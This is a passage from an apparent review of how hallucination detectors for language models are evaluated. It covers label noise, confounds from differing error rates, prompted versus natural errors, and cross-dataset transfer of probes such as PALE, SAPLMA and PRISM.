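Perplexity lost 25 points on TyDi QA, about as much as it lost for Mistral when Janiak and colleagues replaced ROUGE. The detector's scores had not changed, so at least one of the two sets of labels must contain many errors or strongly favour certain kinds of answer. The human studies suggest that the problem is more likely to be in the BLEURT labels, though neither study tested BLEURT.

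PALE's average score hardly changed when a model judged the test answers instead of BLEURT, and its lead over HaloScope grew from about 7 points to about 11. This is some of the better evidence for the method, because it suggests PALE's results don't depend on quirks of BLEURT. The evidence is also stronger because Claude wrote the training answers and the judge was a different company's model.

The GPT-4o test leaves out PALE's strongest competitors, though. It includes neither CoQA nor lexical similarity, which beat PALE on that dataset with the Llama model. It also omits semantic entropy, which held up best when Janiak and colleagues changed the labels. The doubts about how Li and colleagues ran HaloScope also apply to these scores.

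### When error rates differ between question sets

Even with perfect labels, comparisons can be misleading if a test mixes easy and hard questions. In *HalluScan*, Cherif tested four small models on 50 questions from each of three sets, for 200 answers per set. The models were wrong on 93% of answers for TruthfulQA, 74% for Google search questions, and 2.5% for ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

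Cherif ranks the detectors by their AUROC over all 600 answers together, and self-evaluation came first with 0.688. But a program given only the name of the set each question came from could score every TruthfulQA answer high, every search answer medium and every ARC answer low. Its AUROC, calculated from the error rates, would be about 0.91, even though it could not tell a right answer from a wrong one within any set. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) found a similar shortcut in RAGTruth, based on the type of task.

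Scoring each model and question set separately and then averaging the results avoids this shortcut, and it changes which detector scores highest. Comparing several samples then scores 0.686 and self-evaluation 0.627. But the separate scores can depend on very few errors. The 0.932 for comparing samples on ARC-Challenge is based on five wrong answers, all from the same model. The other three models made no mistakes on that set, so AUROC is undefined for 18 of the study's 72 combinations of detector, model and question set.

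The share of wrong answers also affects how well thresholds appear to transfer between datasets. Cherif chose thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another. Those from TruthfulQA gave an average F1 of 0.82 on the search questions and 0.06 on ARC-Challenge. Flagging every answer would give 0.85 on the search questions, because most of the answers are wrong, and 0.05 on ARC-Challenge. The 0.82 therefore doesn't show that the thresholds transferred well.

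### What a fair test needs

A judging model is the best practical source of labels for short answers if people have checked a sample of its verdicts on the same kind of question. Santilli and colleagues warn against using the same model as both the judge and part of the detector, since the two could make the same mistakes. Refusals should be a separate category. For programming tasks, researchers can run the code against a set of tests instead of using a judge.

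Measuring small differences between detectors requires more than one judge. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that the choice of a single judge could shift AUROC with a standard deviation of up to 0.04, or 4 points, which is more than PALE's 3-point lead over HaloScope on TruthfulQA with the Llama model. They propose calculating AUROC separately with each judge's labels and averaging the results. Using four judges roughly halved the variation, and using more than about ten added little. Without such a rule, a researcher can pick the labelling method that most favours a particular detector. Doing this for perplexity raised the share of comparisons in which it ranked in the top three from 13% to 44%.

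The comparison should include answer length as a baseline, which requires no extra answers or model calls. It should also include a language model prompted to judge the answer, since *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) found this competitive with specialised detectors on answers based on retrieved documents.

Researchers can check whether a detector picks up more than answer length by testing it on answers of similar length. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) does this for a detector that uses a model's hidden states. When the answers were split by length into four equal groups, the detector's AUROC was between 0.955 and 0.980 in every group, so length can't explain most of its performance. In the longest tenth of answers, its AUROC was 0.865, but that group had only 31 answers.

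Another check is to correlate a detector's score with answer length after accounting for whether each answer is correct. *The First Token Knows* (2026) applies this check to a confidence score based on an answer's first token. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, accounting for correctness shrank the correlation from between −0.13 and −0.16 to between −0.02 and −0.04. On TriviaQA, the correlation stayed near −0.18 for two of the three models, so their scores still depended somewhat on length.

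Researchers should report results separately for each question set, with the number of wrong answers beside each score. For a method like PALE, they should also check whether a classifier given only the length and wording of the generated training answers can separate the true ones from the false ones. If it can, a detector trained on those answers may be learning the same differences in length and wording.

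## How prompted errors differ from natural ones

Even if the true and false training answers matched in length and style, the false ones could still differ from the mistakes a detector has to catch. A prompted hallucination is a false answer that a model writes on request, while a natural hallucination is one it gives when asked to answer normally. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, separate tests with natural errors from tests with synthetic ones and from tests with conditions arranged to make a model err. They argue that a score depends on both the detector and the test, so a high score on synthetic errors may not carry over to natural ones.

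Planted errors are cheaper to collect than natural ones, and *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* points out that the researcher also knows exactly which words are wrong.

### What a request for a false answer changes

A model answering normally might just wrongly name Jeddah as the capital of Saudi Arabia, while one following PALE's "mythmaker" template might also invent a royal decree and a minister's speech. A detector trained on the template's answers could learn to flag those details but miss a wrong answer without them.

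In the financial question set that *Beyond Binary Detection* analyses, the shortest faithful answer has one word and the shortest false one has 28, so a reader who knows no finance could tell that any answer under 28 words is faithful. Natural errors also tend to be long, as *The Illusion of Progress* found for Mistral, but a detector trained on data like this question set may give length far too much weight.

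Prompted and natural errors also occur on different questions. Suppose the reader model answers each of 1,000 questions once and gets 700 right. A generator model writes a false answer to each of the 1,000, so 70% of the prompted errors are on questions that the reader model gets right. All 300 natural errors are on the other 300 questions.

On the 700 easier questions, a false answer conflicts with something the reader model has learned, and the model's hidden states may reflect that conflict. A natural error often involves no such conflict. Natural errors also cluster on hard questions, so a detector can do fairly well just by recognising hard questions. A detector can't learn to do this from PALE's training data, because each question comes with one true and one false answer. This pairing may help the detector learn about truth rather than difficulty, but it also prevents the detector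 from learning to use difficulty as a clue.

Planted errors usually come one at a time, but natural errors may occur together. *OptArgus* (2026) covers language models that turn descriptions of optimisation problems into mathematical form. Its test includes single planted errors and the outputs of 13 models on the same 484 problems. A natural output can contain several interacting errors, and the finer error types were hard to label consistently.

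Artificial errors also vary widely. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) tested detectors that compare the meaning of an answer with a source text. When the false answers were swapped in from other questions, the false-positive rate was 0%. On HaluEval it was 100%, so the detectors flagged every faithful answer. ChatGPT wrote HaluEval's errors on request, although the paper calls them real. The result shows that plausible prompted errors are much harder to detect than swapped answers, but not how either compares with natural errors.

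### Whether hidden states reveal the request

A probe has another problem if the reader model wrote the training answers itself. Hidden states saved while the model is writing depend partly on the request for a false answer, so the probe may learn to detect that request, which is absent when a model hallucinates naturally.

Instructions to deceive seem to affect a model's hidden states. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on judging factual statements under truthful, neutral and deceptive instructions. It describes a "flip" in the hidden states only under the deceptive instructions. The models answered only "True" or "False", so this is indirect evidence about longer invented answers.

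A program can easily avoid this problem by dropping the instruction and running only the question and answer through the reader model, as PALE does. The hidden states then depend only on the text, regardless of who wrote it. If Claude and Llama both answer a question with "The capital is Jeddah", Llama's hidden states for the two texts are identical. Only the wording can carry a trace of the request, even if the reader model wrote the answer.

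The wording can still matter a lot. PALE's test answers come from beam search, which keeps several candidate answers (here five) during generation and picks the most probable. The reader model therefore gave the test's natural errors a high probability, but it may give Claude's inventions a low one. A detector that treated low probability as a sign of falsehood would do well on the inventions and badly on the natural errors.

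Li and colleagues compared generator models, including the Llama model that also served as the reader, and found little difference in results. This suggests it matters little whether the reader model or another one writes the training answers. But every generator wrote its errors on request, so the comparison doesn't cover natural errors.

*Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (2024) compared classifiers trained on errors a model had made despite knowing the answer with classifiers trained on a generic dataset that ignored what the model knew. On TriviaQA, the first group was significantly better at detecting errors made despite knowing the answer. For a Mistral model, only the classifiers trained on its own errors could also predict an error before the model made it. The test favoured the first group because its training errors were of the same kind as the test errors,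 but the advantage is relevant in practice because a deployed detector also has to catch its own model's errors.

### The critique from machine translation

Researchers in machine translation have studied this problem for longer. They usually reserve the word "hallucination" for a translation that has lost its connection to the source. In one example, a German sentence about the price of buses and the underground in Stockholm came out as one about a hotel near the station. Such hallucinations are rare, so some researchers make small changes to the input until the system produces one. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) distinguishes these "hallucinations under perturbation" from natural ones.

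Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, studied natural hallucinations. They trained a German-to-English system and had it translate about 1.3 million ordinary sentences. Professional translators then checked 3,415 translations that various detectors had scored as suspicious. Of these, 294 (9%) were hallucinations and 60% were correct.

One of those detectors was trained on planted errors. Its developers used a language model to replace random words in translations, then trained a classifier to find the replaced words. Most of the translations it flagged were correct, and it was one of the worst at finding hallucinations. The best detector that didn't need a reference translation was the average log-probability of the translation's tokens, which requires no training.

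Guerreiro and colleagues had expected the classifier to perform poorly because it might mistake a harmless synonym for a replaced word, and because its training data probably contained no translation as badly wrong as a real hallucination. A rule that earlier researchers had used on unfamiliar kinds of text also failed, flagging only 2 of the 1.3 million translations.

Part of the classifier's failure comes from a difference in definitions. Guerreiro and colleagues count a mistranslated name or date as an ordinary error rather than a hallucination, while the classifier had learned to find small changes like these. Planted errors may be a better match for question answering, where a single wrong name is a typical hallucination. But the difference in definitions doesn't explain why most of the translations the classifier flagged were correct.

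Making synthetic errors more fluent doesn't necessarily make them natural. *Alleviating Distribution Shift in Synthetic Data for Machine Translation Quality Estimation* (2025) reports that one newer method produced fluent translations with accurate labels, but its errors looked unnatural compared with those of advanced translation systems.

However, some evidence suggests that signs of hallucination found in induced errors also help detect natural ones. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023) gave translation models altered sentences and looked for internal signs of hallucination, such as how much the source words contributed to the output. A small classifier based on those signs also worked on hand-labelled natural hallucinations and was more accurate than detectors based on large pre-trained models.

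The two results may differ because the errors arose in different ways. In the first case, a program edited a finished translation. In the second, the translation model made the errors itself, although on an altered input. If this explains the difference, a detector for question answering might learn more from errors a model makes after an unhelpful introduction, as in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, than from errors it writes on request.

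Researchers can at least check whether a detector relies on the style of the altered text. In *Fact over Fiction*, Obeysekara and Jayatilleke (2026) trained a detector on altered English translations of Sinhala sentences. Its AUROC was 0.970 on similar alterations but fell to chance when they removed or shuffled the Sinhala source sentences, so the detector could not identify alterations from the style of the English text alone. All the errors in that test were planted, so it doesn't show how well the detector finds natural ones.

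### Planted errors and genuine mistakes in peer reviews

In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on planted errors and tested it on genuine mistakes. They collected reviews of papers submitted to ICLR and NeurIPS, two machine-learning conferences, and had the open model Qwen3-32B alter sentences in the reviews so that they no longer matched the paper. The instructions for these changes came from a tree of 265 concepts, with main branches such as wrong numbers, wrong names and exaggeration. They then fine-tuned models to detect the altered reviews.

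For the test, two experts compared 1,161 real NeurIPS reviews with the papers they reviewed, without using any detector's output. They found 20 reviews with false claims about the paper. The table compares models trained on planted errors in ICLR reviews with models given only a prompt.

| Detector | Genuine errors found (of 20) | Clean reviews flagged (of 1,141) | Share of flags that are right |
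|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, trained | 20 | 252 | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B, prompt only | 19 | 337 | 5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained | 16 | 264 | 6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, prompt only | 14 | 388 | 3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prompt only | 20 | 376 | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, prompt only | 17 | 3 | 85% |

The trained Qwen3-32B found all 20 genuine errors but also wrongly flagged 252 reviews, a false-positive rate of 22.1%. That is about 13 false alarms per error. A conference could still save work by rereading only the 272 flagged reviews instead of all 1,161.

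Finding all 20 errors is only weak evidence that training on planted errors improves detection, because the same model found 19 without the training. With only 20 errors, the true detection rate could also be as low as about 83%. The clearer benefit is that false flags fell from 337 to 252, a drop too large to be chance. Claude Opus 4.7 with a prompt would still be more useful for most users, because it missed three errors but raised only three false flags.

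The detector lost some accuracy on real reviews. When Lin and colleagues tested it on planted errors in NeurIPS reviews, it caught 85% of them, and 87% of its flags were correct. If half of those reviews contained errors, it flagged about 13% of the clean ones, compared with 22% of the clean ones in the real set. The share of correct flags fell much further, from 87% to 7%, mostly because genuine errors were rare, occurring in only 1.7% of the real reviews.

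The genuine errors were also made by human reviewers, not by a language model. In a separate check of 200 flagged cases, Lin and colleagues confirmed 11 errors. One reviewer had named the model Phi-3 where the paper used Phi-2, and another had written "minimizes" where the paper's aim was to maximise. These slips closely resemble planted edits, but they may not be typical, because the check covered only cases the detector had flagged. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that natural errors may involve failures of reasoning that are hard to imitate by editing a sentence.

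To test whether the detector had merely learned the quirks of Qwen3-32B's edits, they also made new test sets with Mistral Small 3.1 and Llama 3.3 70B as the editors. The detector's F1 on whole reviews fell by 1 to 2 points with Mistral and rose by up to 2 points with Llama, so it hadn't learned only Qwen's habits. But all three editors followed the same instructions, so the detector could still rely on features common to any error planted this way.

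The choice of generator mattered a little more for Xie and colleagues than in *HalluPeer*. Their detectors' average F1 fell from 0.938 to 0.912 when the same amount of training data came from a mixture of models instead of one. They conclude that different models' errors have different distributions. Changing the generator may have had less effect in *HalluPeer* because most of each review stays as a person wrote it.

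### Learning the wrong error rate

Artificial training data usually contain far more errors than normal model output. Huang and Lane (2026), in *SHAM-Bench*, examined how this affects detectors that mark the false words in a text. Their test has 6,461 human-labelled examples from six tasks, including summarisation and translation. They examined two fine-tuned detectors more closely and found that both tended to reproduce the error rate of their training data, whatever the error rate in the test.

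One detector, PsiloQA, was trained on synthetic data in which 96% of the examples contained an error. Its F1 was 0.556 on a question set where 33% of the words were hallucinated, but only 0.072 on RAGTruth's questions, where 4% were. It marked far too much text as false when errors were rare. The other detector was trained on RAGTruth's human-labelled summaries, which contain few errors, and it marked too little text as false on other sets of summaries. RAGTruth's errors are natural, so training on natural errors does not by itself solve the problem.

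The F1 scores make the effect look larger than it is, because F1 falls when errors become rarer even if the detector behaves the same way. A detector that catches 80% of wrong answers and flags 10% of correct ones has an F1 of 0.84 if half of the answers are wrong, but 0.43 if 5% are. Huang and Lane's comparison of how much text the detectors marked with how much was false is better evidence that the detectors had learned the wrong rate.

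Half of PALE's training data are false, but this proportion may affect its score less than a fine-tuned classifier's, because the score doesn't use the sizes of the true and false sets. The threshold would still have to suit the real error rate. Huang and Lane didn't test detectors that use hidden states, so their results don't show how much the proportion matters for probes.

### A direct test for PALE

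PALE's main results provide some evidence that prompted errors are useful for training. The detector learns from Claude's prompted answers but is tested on answers the reader model gave normally, so its AUROC of 0.58 to 0.85 measures how well it transfers from prompted to natural errors. Li and colleagues don't report how much better it would do if trained on natural errors.

The closest available figure comes from Du and colleagues, whose classifier, trained on real labels, scored 0.810 on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.732 for PALE on what was probably the same Llama model. But the two methods calculate their scores differently, and the test was small, so the prompted errors may not have caused the gap.

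A direct test would change only the answers and keep the reader model, the questions and the scoring method the same. It would produce four results, and Li and colleagues report one of them.

| Training answers | Test on prompted errors | Test on natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted | not reported | 0.58 to 0.85 |
| Natural | not reported | not reported |

The detector trained on prompted errors might do well on prompted errors but badly on natural ones. That could mean it had learned the style of deliberately invented text, or that natural errors are harder to detect. The detector trained on natural errors would help distinguish these explanations. If it did much better on natural errors than the first detector, the problem would be the prompted training data.

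In *HalluGen* (2025), a paper on programs that restore damaged images, a detector trained on synthetic errors had an AUROC of 0.91 and 0.77 on two kinds of synthetic error, and 0.73 on real ones. The paper presents this as successful transfer, but without a detector trained on real errors for comparison, there is no way to tell whether 0.73 is close to the best achievable score.

For PALE, the natural training answers would come from the reader model, with labels from a judging model. They should replace Claude's true answers as well as its false ones, because otherwise the detector could learn to tell the two models' styles apart. The two training sets should also be the same size and have similar answer lengths. TriviaQA would suit this better than TruthfulQA. A quarter of it is 2,490 questions, enough to measure an AUROC near 0.8 with a standard error of about 0.01 if half of the answers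 are wrong.

A third training set could contain prompted false answers only to questions that the reader model gets wrong. If training on this set worked as well as training on natural errors, the choice of questions would explain the gap. If it worked no better than training on PALE's usual data, the more likely cause would be the way models write false answers on request.

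## Whether detectors work on new subjects and tasks

Even a detector trained on natural errors may fail when the subject or task changes. A company might train one on trivia and then use it to check legal advice or summaries of medical notes. Most published scores come from held-out examples in the training dataset, so they are a poor guide to how well a detector would work after such a change.

### How a detector can learn the dataset

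The responses in RAGTruth come from three tasks: answering everyday questions from supplied passages, summarising news articles, and describing a business from data in JSON, a format made up of labelled fields. In one business description, Llama 2 7B wrote that a restaurant had free WiFi, although the data listed WiFi as "no".

Dubanowska and colleagues tested a rule that flags every business description and nothing else. On Llama 2 7B's responses, the rule had an AUROC of 0.712. ReDeEP, a leading detector, measures how much the model attends to the source text and how strongly its stored knowledge changes its predictions. It scored 0.733, while SAPLMA scored 0.704, slightly below the rule.

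The rule works because the model hallucinated far more often in business descriptions than in other responses. The published results imply that 123 of the 150 business descriptions in the test contained a hallucination, compared with 103 of the 300 other responses. The rule catches 54% of the hallucinated responses and passes 88% of the faithful ones. For a detector that gives only yes-or-no verdicts, AUROC is the average of these two shares, here 0.71.

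| Task | Responses with a hallucination | ReDeEP's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Business descriptions | 82% | 0.395 |
| Question answering | 35% | 0.636 |
| Summaries | 34% | 0.577 |
| All three together | 50% | 0.732 |

ReDeEP's overall score is higher than its score on any single task. As in *HalluScan*, a detector can raise its overall score on pooled data just by rating the more error-prone group as more likely to contain hallucinations. On the business descriptions alone, ReDeEP did worse than guessing.

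The shortcut doesn't explain all of ReDeEP's performance. On Llama 2 13B's responses, ReDeEP scored 0.668 on business descriptions and 0.650 on questions, so it detected some errors within those tasks. But its overall score of 0.82 was close to the rule's 0.81.

Probes can easily use the same shortcut. When Dubanowska and colleagues trained a logistic regression on Llama 2 7B's hidden states to recognise the JSON task, it made no mistakes on the test set. A probe trained on all three tasks can therefore lower its training error by recognising the task, even if it doesn't learn to recognise false claims.

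### Training on one dataset and testing on another

The team also trained detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, and vice versa. Both datasets include questions about a supplied passage, so the change in task is not extreme. The table shows AUROC for Llama 2 7B. One of the classifiers uses features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a hidden state as a long list of features, most of them inactive.

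| Detector | Trained and tested on SQuAD | Trained on RAGTruth, tested on SQuAD | Trained on SQuAD, tested on RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Random forest | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Sparse-autoencoder classifier | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| SAPLMA | not reported | 0.55 | not reported |
| ReDeEP | 0.52 | 0.52 | not reported |

The first three detectors lost nearly all of their advantage over guessing. ReDeEP isn't a trained classifier, but researchers tune its settings on a dataset. It scored 0.52 on SQuAD with either set of settings, so poor transfer doesn't explain its low score there.

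The figures for the first three detectors may overstate the failure, because they seem to be calculated from yes-or-no verdicts instead of scores. Within RAGTruth, for example, the sparse-autoencoder classifier flagged every answer in six of the nine combinations of training and test task, and its AUROC was exactly 0.5000 each time, which would almost never happen with scores. If a detector's scores all rise on a new dataset, it may flag every answer while still scoring false answers higher than true ones. Its AUROC from scores would then be well above 0.5, and a new threshold would make it useful again.

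SAPLMA's AUROC seems to have been calculated from its scores rather than from its final labels, because it differed from 0.5 even where the classifier flagged every answer. The AUROC on SQuAD was 0.55, close to guessing, but it was only 0.57 on RAGTruth's own questions, so there was little performance to lose. The test shows that these detectors can't be used unchanged on a new dataset, but it is weaker evidence that their scores contain no useful information there.

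### Six subjects and five models

Earlier work found that fewer than 0.1% of the neurons in a model's feed-forward layers were enough to predict hallucinations on trivia questions. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) tested whether the same neurons predict errors in other subjects.

They ran five open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on 1,000 questions from each of six datasets. For every neuron, they multiplied its activation by the length of its output weight vector. They then trained a logistic regression to predict wrong answers from these numbers, with a penalty that set most of its weights to zero, leaving a small group of neurons. They tested the classifier for each subject on all six subjects, which gives 36 combinations per model and 180 in total.

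The average AUROC was 0.783 when the training and test subjects were the same and 0.563 when they differed. The paper reports this as a loss of about 28%. Guessing would give 0.5, so the classifiers lost 78% of their advantage over guessing. The table shows the average over the five models.

| Trained on | General | Legal | Financial | Science | Moral | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.861 | 0.582 | 0.617 | 0.604 | 0.634 | 0.510 |
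| Legal | 0.525 | 0.796 | 0.556 | 0.698 | 0.552 | 0.517 |
| Financial | 0.526 | 0.595 | 0.811 | 0.560 | 0.602 | 0.494 |
| Science | 0.559 | 0.722 | 0.542 | 0.802 | 0.572 | 0.523 |
| Moral | 0.601 | 0.578 | 0.618 | 0.547 | 0.846 | 0.530 |
| Code | 0.470 | 0.507 | 0.508 | 0.542 | 0.508 | 0.585 |

Transfer was best between law and science. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest this is because both require structured logical reasoning, but a simpler explanation may be that both datasets are multiple-choice tests. The six datasets differ in task as well as subject. The financial task is to label the sentiment of a sentence, the moral task is to judge an action, and the code task is to decide whether a program has a security flaw. A wrong sentiment label is an error, but few people would call it a hallucination. The low scores therefore combine the effects of a new subject, a new task and a new answer format.

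Some classifiers did much worse than chance. One trained on Nemotron-Mini-4B's errors in code had an AUROC of 0.210 on the same model's moral judgements. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that neurons linked to errors in one subject are linked to correct answers in another. Answer format could also produce this result. If a model says "yes" too often on the code questions and "no" too often on the moral ones, a classifier trained on code could learn that "yes" means a likely error, which would be backwards for the moral questions. Some test groups were also very small. The smallest had 26 answers, so an AUROC near 0.5 would have a standard error of at least 0.11.

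The average gap of 0.22 is too large and consistent to be chance, since it was at least 0.16 in every model. But the neurons don't seem to cause the errors. When Vaddi and Vaddi switched them off or amplified them in three of the models, the share of wrong answers changed by less than one percentage point.

### Negated sentences

A detector can fail even when the subject stays the same. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt SAPLMA on LLaMA 30B and tested it on negated sentences, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", about half of which were true.

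Probes trained without negated sentences were 81–83% accurate on ordinary scientific facts, depending on the layer, but only 37–41% accurate on negated ones. On statements about companies, accuracy fell from 72–77% to 43–56%. A probe that completely ignored the word "not" would do even worse, because it would misclassify the negation of every statement it classified correctly.

Levinstein and Herrmann then added the ordinary versions of the scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data. Accuracy on the negated facts rose only a little, to between 53% and 60%. Training on both the facts and examples of negation was still not enough for the probes to classify the negated facts reliably.

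Contrast-consistent search failed in a different way, by detecting negation to satisfy its training objective. Levinstein and Herrmann trained it on statements paired with their negations, and its accuracy was between 50% and 57%. At the last layer, it gave ordinary statements an average score of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, even though the researchers had subtracted the average difference between the two groups.

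They compare the problem to that of a classifier that learns to tell cows from camels using photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. It may learn to recognise the background, and so label a cow on a beach as a camel. Similarly, a probe could learn to detect "true and contains no negation", "true and commonly believed" or "true and written in the style of Wikipedia". Each of these would fit SAPLMA's training data about as well as truth does.

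Better data can rule out some of these alternatives, but researchers can label only statements that are fairly clearly true or false. The training and test data therefore leave out disputed claims, where a detector would be especially useful.

### Whether different tasks share a truth signal

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, tested transfer between ten datasets, including trivia, maths, film reviews and common-sense puzzles. They used four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and let them answer freely. Their probes read the hidden state at the end of the answer itself, for example at "Hartford" in a longer sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For Mistral 7B Instruct, reading there instead of at the last token of the response raised AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85 on TriviaQA and from 0.74 to 0.92 on maths.

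Most of the probes' scores on other datasets were above 0.5, but this does not by itself show that the probes transferred, because the team reported whichever was higher, the AUROC or 1 minus the AUROC. They did this so that a probe with reversed predictions would still count as having found a signal, but it means that no score can fall below 0.5 and that even a random probe would usually score slightly above it.

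The more informative comparison was with the lowest raw score the model gave to any token of the answer, a baseline that needs no training. The probes seldom beat this baseline on a new dataset, so a probe could transfer just by picking up the model's uncertainty about its next token, which the output already shows. The comparison is demanding, but it is the right one for a user, because a probe that can't beat token scores isn't worth training.

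Probes did transfer between some tasks that need similar skills. They worked across three sets of factual questions, and across three sets that test common sense or whether one sentence follows from another. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several truthfulness signals, each tied to a skill. Transfer between TriviaQA and maths didn't fit this pattern, because it worked in only one direction.

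The team also chose the layer and token for each test dataset using labelled answers from that dataset. Someone moving a detector to an unlabelled task couldn't do this, so the transfer scores are probably somewhat too high.

### Training on more varied data

A probe trained on one dataset may learn that dataset's quirks. Training on several should then help, because a quirk of one is unlikely to predict errors in all of them. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) report that a probe trained only on TruthfulQA transferred poorly, with an average accuracy close to 50% on eight other datasets. Training probes on many datasets together improved transfer to new ones.

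Earlier results with SAPLMA also suggest that training on more varied topics helps. Using the middle layer, SAPLMA was 83% accurate on new topics when Azaria and Mitchell trained it on five topics, but only 58% accurate when Zhang, Yu and colleagues trained it on one. The second test used the chat version of Llama 2 7B and less training data, so the number of topics may not explain the whole difference.

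Varied training data can also help with negation. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, confirmed that the difference between true and false statements looks different in a model's hidden states when the sentences contain "not". Their classifier, designed to allow for this, separated simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy. It was also 95% accurate on more complex lies, but lies are deliberately false, so this doesn't show that the classifier would catch hallucinations.

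This approach requires collecting and labeling data from many tasks, and it may still fail on a task unlike any of them.

### PALE on four question sets

Li and colleagues tested whether PALE transfers by training it on each of their four question sets and testing it on the others. They report an average of about 72%, which is labeled accuracy in the text and AUROC in the figure. If it is AUROC, the loss was small, because PALE averaged 74% when trained and tested on questions from the same set.

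Testing across these four sets is much easier than moving from trivia to law or from questions to summaries. All four ask for short answers to factual questions. Claude wrote the training answers for all of them from the same prompts, and the same program labelled the test answers. If PALE had learned to rely on the style of Claude's false answers in one set, or on a link between answer length and the labels, the same shortcut would probably work on the other three.

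The test also doesn't compare PALE with any other detector. If the average token probability transferred equally well, PALE would add little despite its 72%. Li and colleagues say their work covers only question answering, and name summarisation as a task that needs more study. So there is no evidence yet that PALE works on other tasks.

### Asking about the truth before reading the hidden states

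Zhang, Yu and colleagues wanted better transfer without collecting data from more subjects. Their method, PRISM, puts each statement in a prompt with a question about its truth before a probe reads the hidden states. They reason that a model's hidden states mostly help it predict the next token, so they contain a lot about the statement's subject and wording. After a question such as "Is the above statement correct?", the next token depends mainly on whether the statement is true.

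The method has four steps:

1. Write a question with a slot for the statement, and have a language model write alternatives. GPT-4o wrote ten.
2. Put labelled statements into each version and collect the hidden states of the last token.
3. Choose the wording for which the variance ratio, defined below, is highest.
4. Train a probe on the hidden states for that wording, and use the same wording for every new statement.

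The variance ratio measures how much of the variation in the hidden states lies along the line between true and false statements. It starts from θ, the average true vector minus the average false one, as in the mass-mean probe. If Σ is the covariance matrix of all the statements' vectors around their overall average, the ratio is

R = (θᵀΣθ / ‖θ‖²) / tr(Σ),

where ‖θ‖ is the length of θ and tr(Σ) is the total variance over all directions. If the variance is 3 along θ and 17 over all the other directions, R = 3/20 = 0.15. The statements alone had an average ratio of 0.07. The winning question, "Does the statement '[statement]' accurately reflect the truth?", raised it to 0.15.

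A question also made the truth directions of different subjects more alike. The team measured this with the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. For cities and inventions, the cosine rose from 0.25 to 0.85, so the angle fell from about 75 to 31 degrees.

A probe trained on some subjects should work on others because, after a yes-or-no question, a model's last hidden state has to lead to "Yes" or "No" whatever the subject. True statements about cities and inventions should therefore lead to similar vectors. The probe may partly be detecting the answer the model is about to give, although Zhang, Yu and colleagues found that the probe was more accurate than the model's answers.

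The table shows accuracy at the last layer of Llama 2 7B Chat. For the first row, the team trained probes on one subject and tested them on the other five. For the other rows, they trained on ordinary statements and tested on other kinds of sentences.

| Test | SAPLMA | SAPLMA with PRISM | Mass-mean probe | Mass-mean probe with PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New subjects | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
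| Sentences with "not" | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Two statements joined by "and" | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| Two statements joined by "or" | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.56 |

The improvement on new subjects is large but uneven. With SAPLMA, accuracy rose from 0.67 to 0.89 on cities but stayed at about 0.75 on scientific facts.

PRISM barely helped with sentences joined by "or", possibly because the probes detect whether a sentence contains a false part. That works for "and", because one false part makes the whole sentence false. But "Paris is in France or Rome is in Spain" is true despite its false second half. If half of the "or" sentences are true and their two parts are true independently of each other, a probe that flagged every sentence with a false part as false would be right only about 59% of the time. The team didn't test this explanation, but the low scores fit it fairly well.

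All ten wordings of the question improved the mass-mean probe, from 0.56 to between 0.69 and 0.77, so asking a question mattered more than how it was worded. The wording with the highest variance ratio scored 0.75, compared with an average of 0.73 for all ten, so choosing by the ratio was modestly better than choosing at random. The team calculated the ratios from labelled statements on all six subjects, including those used for testing. This slightly weakens the claim that PRISM needs data from only one subject, but the improvement from every wording suggests that it made little difference.

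PALE uses prompts to make a generator model write training answers, while PRISM gives the reader model a prompt along with an already labeled statement, to change the hidden states that the probe reads. Answers written with PALE's prompts could be put inside PRISM's question, although neither paper tests this. Each answer would then need an extra pass through the model, because the hidden states from writing it were computed without the question about its truth.

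The main weakness of the evidence for PRISM is that the test statements are short, simple and mostly made from tables. A detector that transfers better between such statements may not work better on a chatbot's own answers.

### Adding "True" or "False" to an answer

Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tried a related idea on answers that models wrote themselves. They added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained a probe to predict whether the added word was right. A correct answer followed by "True" or a wrong answer followed by "False" counts as agreement, and the other two combinations count as disagreement. The training data contain equal numbers of all four combinations.

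The probes were trained on TriviaQA and also tested on HaluEval's questions without the passages and on PopQA, which asks about less well-known people and things. The table compares these probes' AUROC with that of ordinary probes on the last token of the answer.

| Model | Probe | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Ordinary | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| | With added word | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
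| Llama 3.2 3B | Ordinary | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
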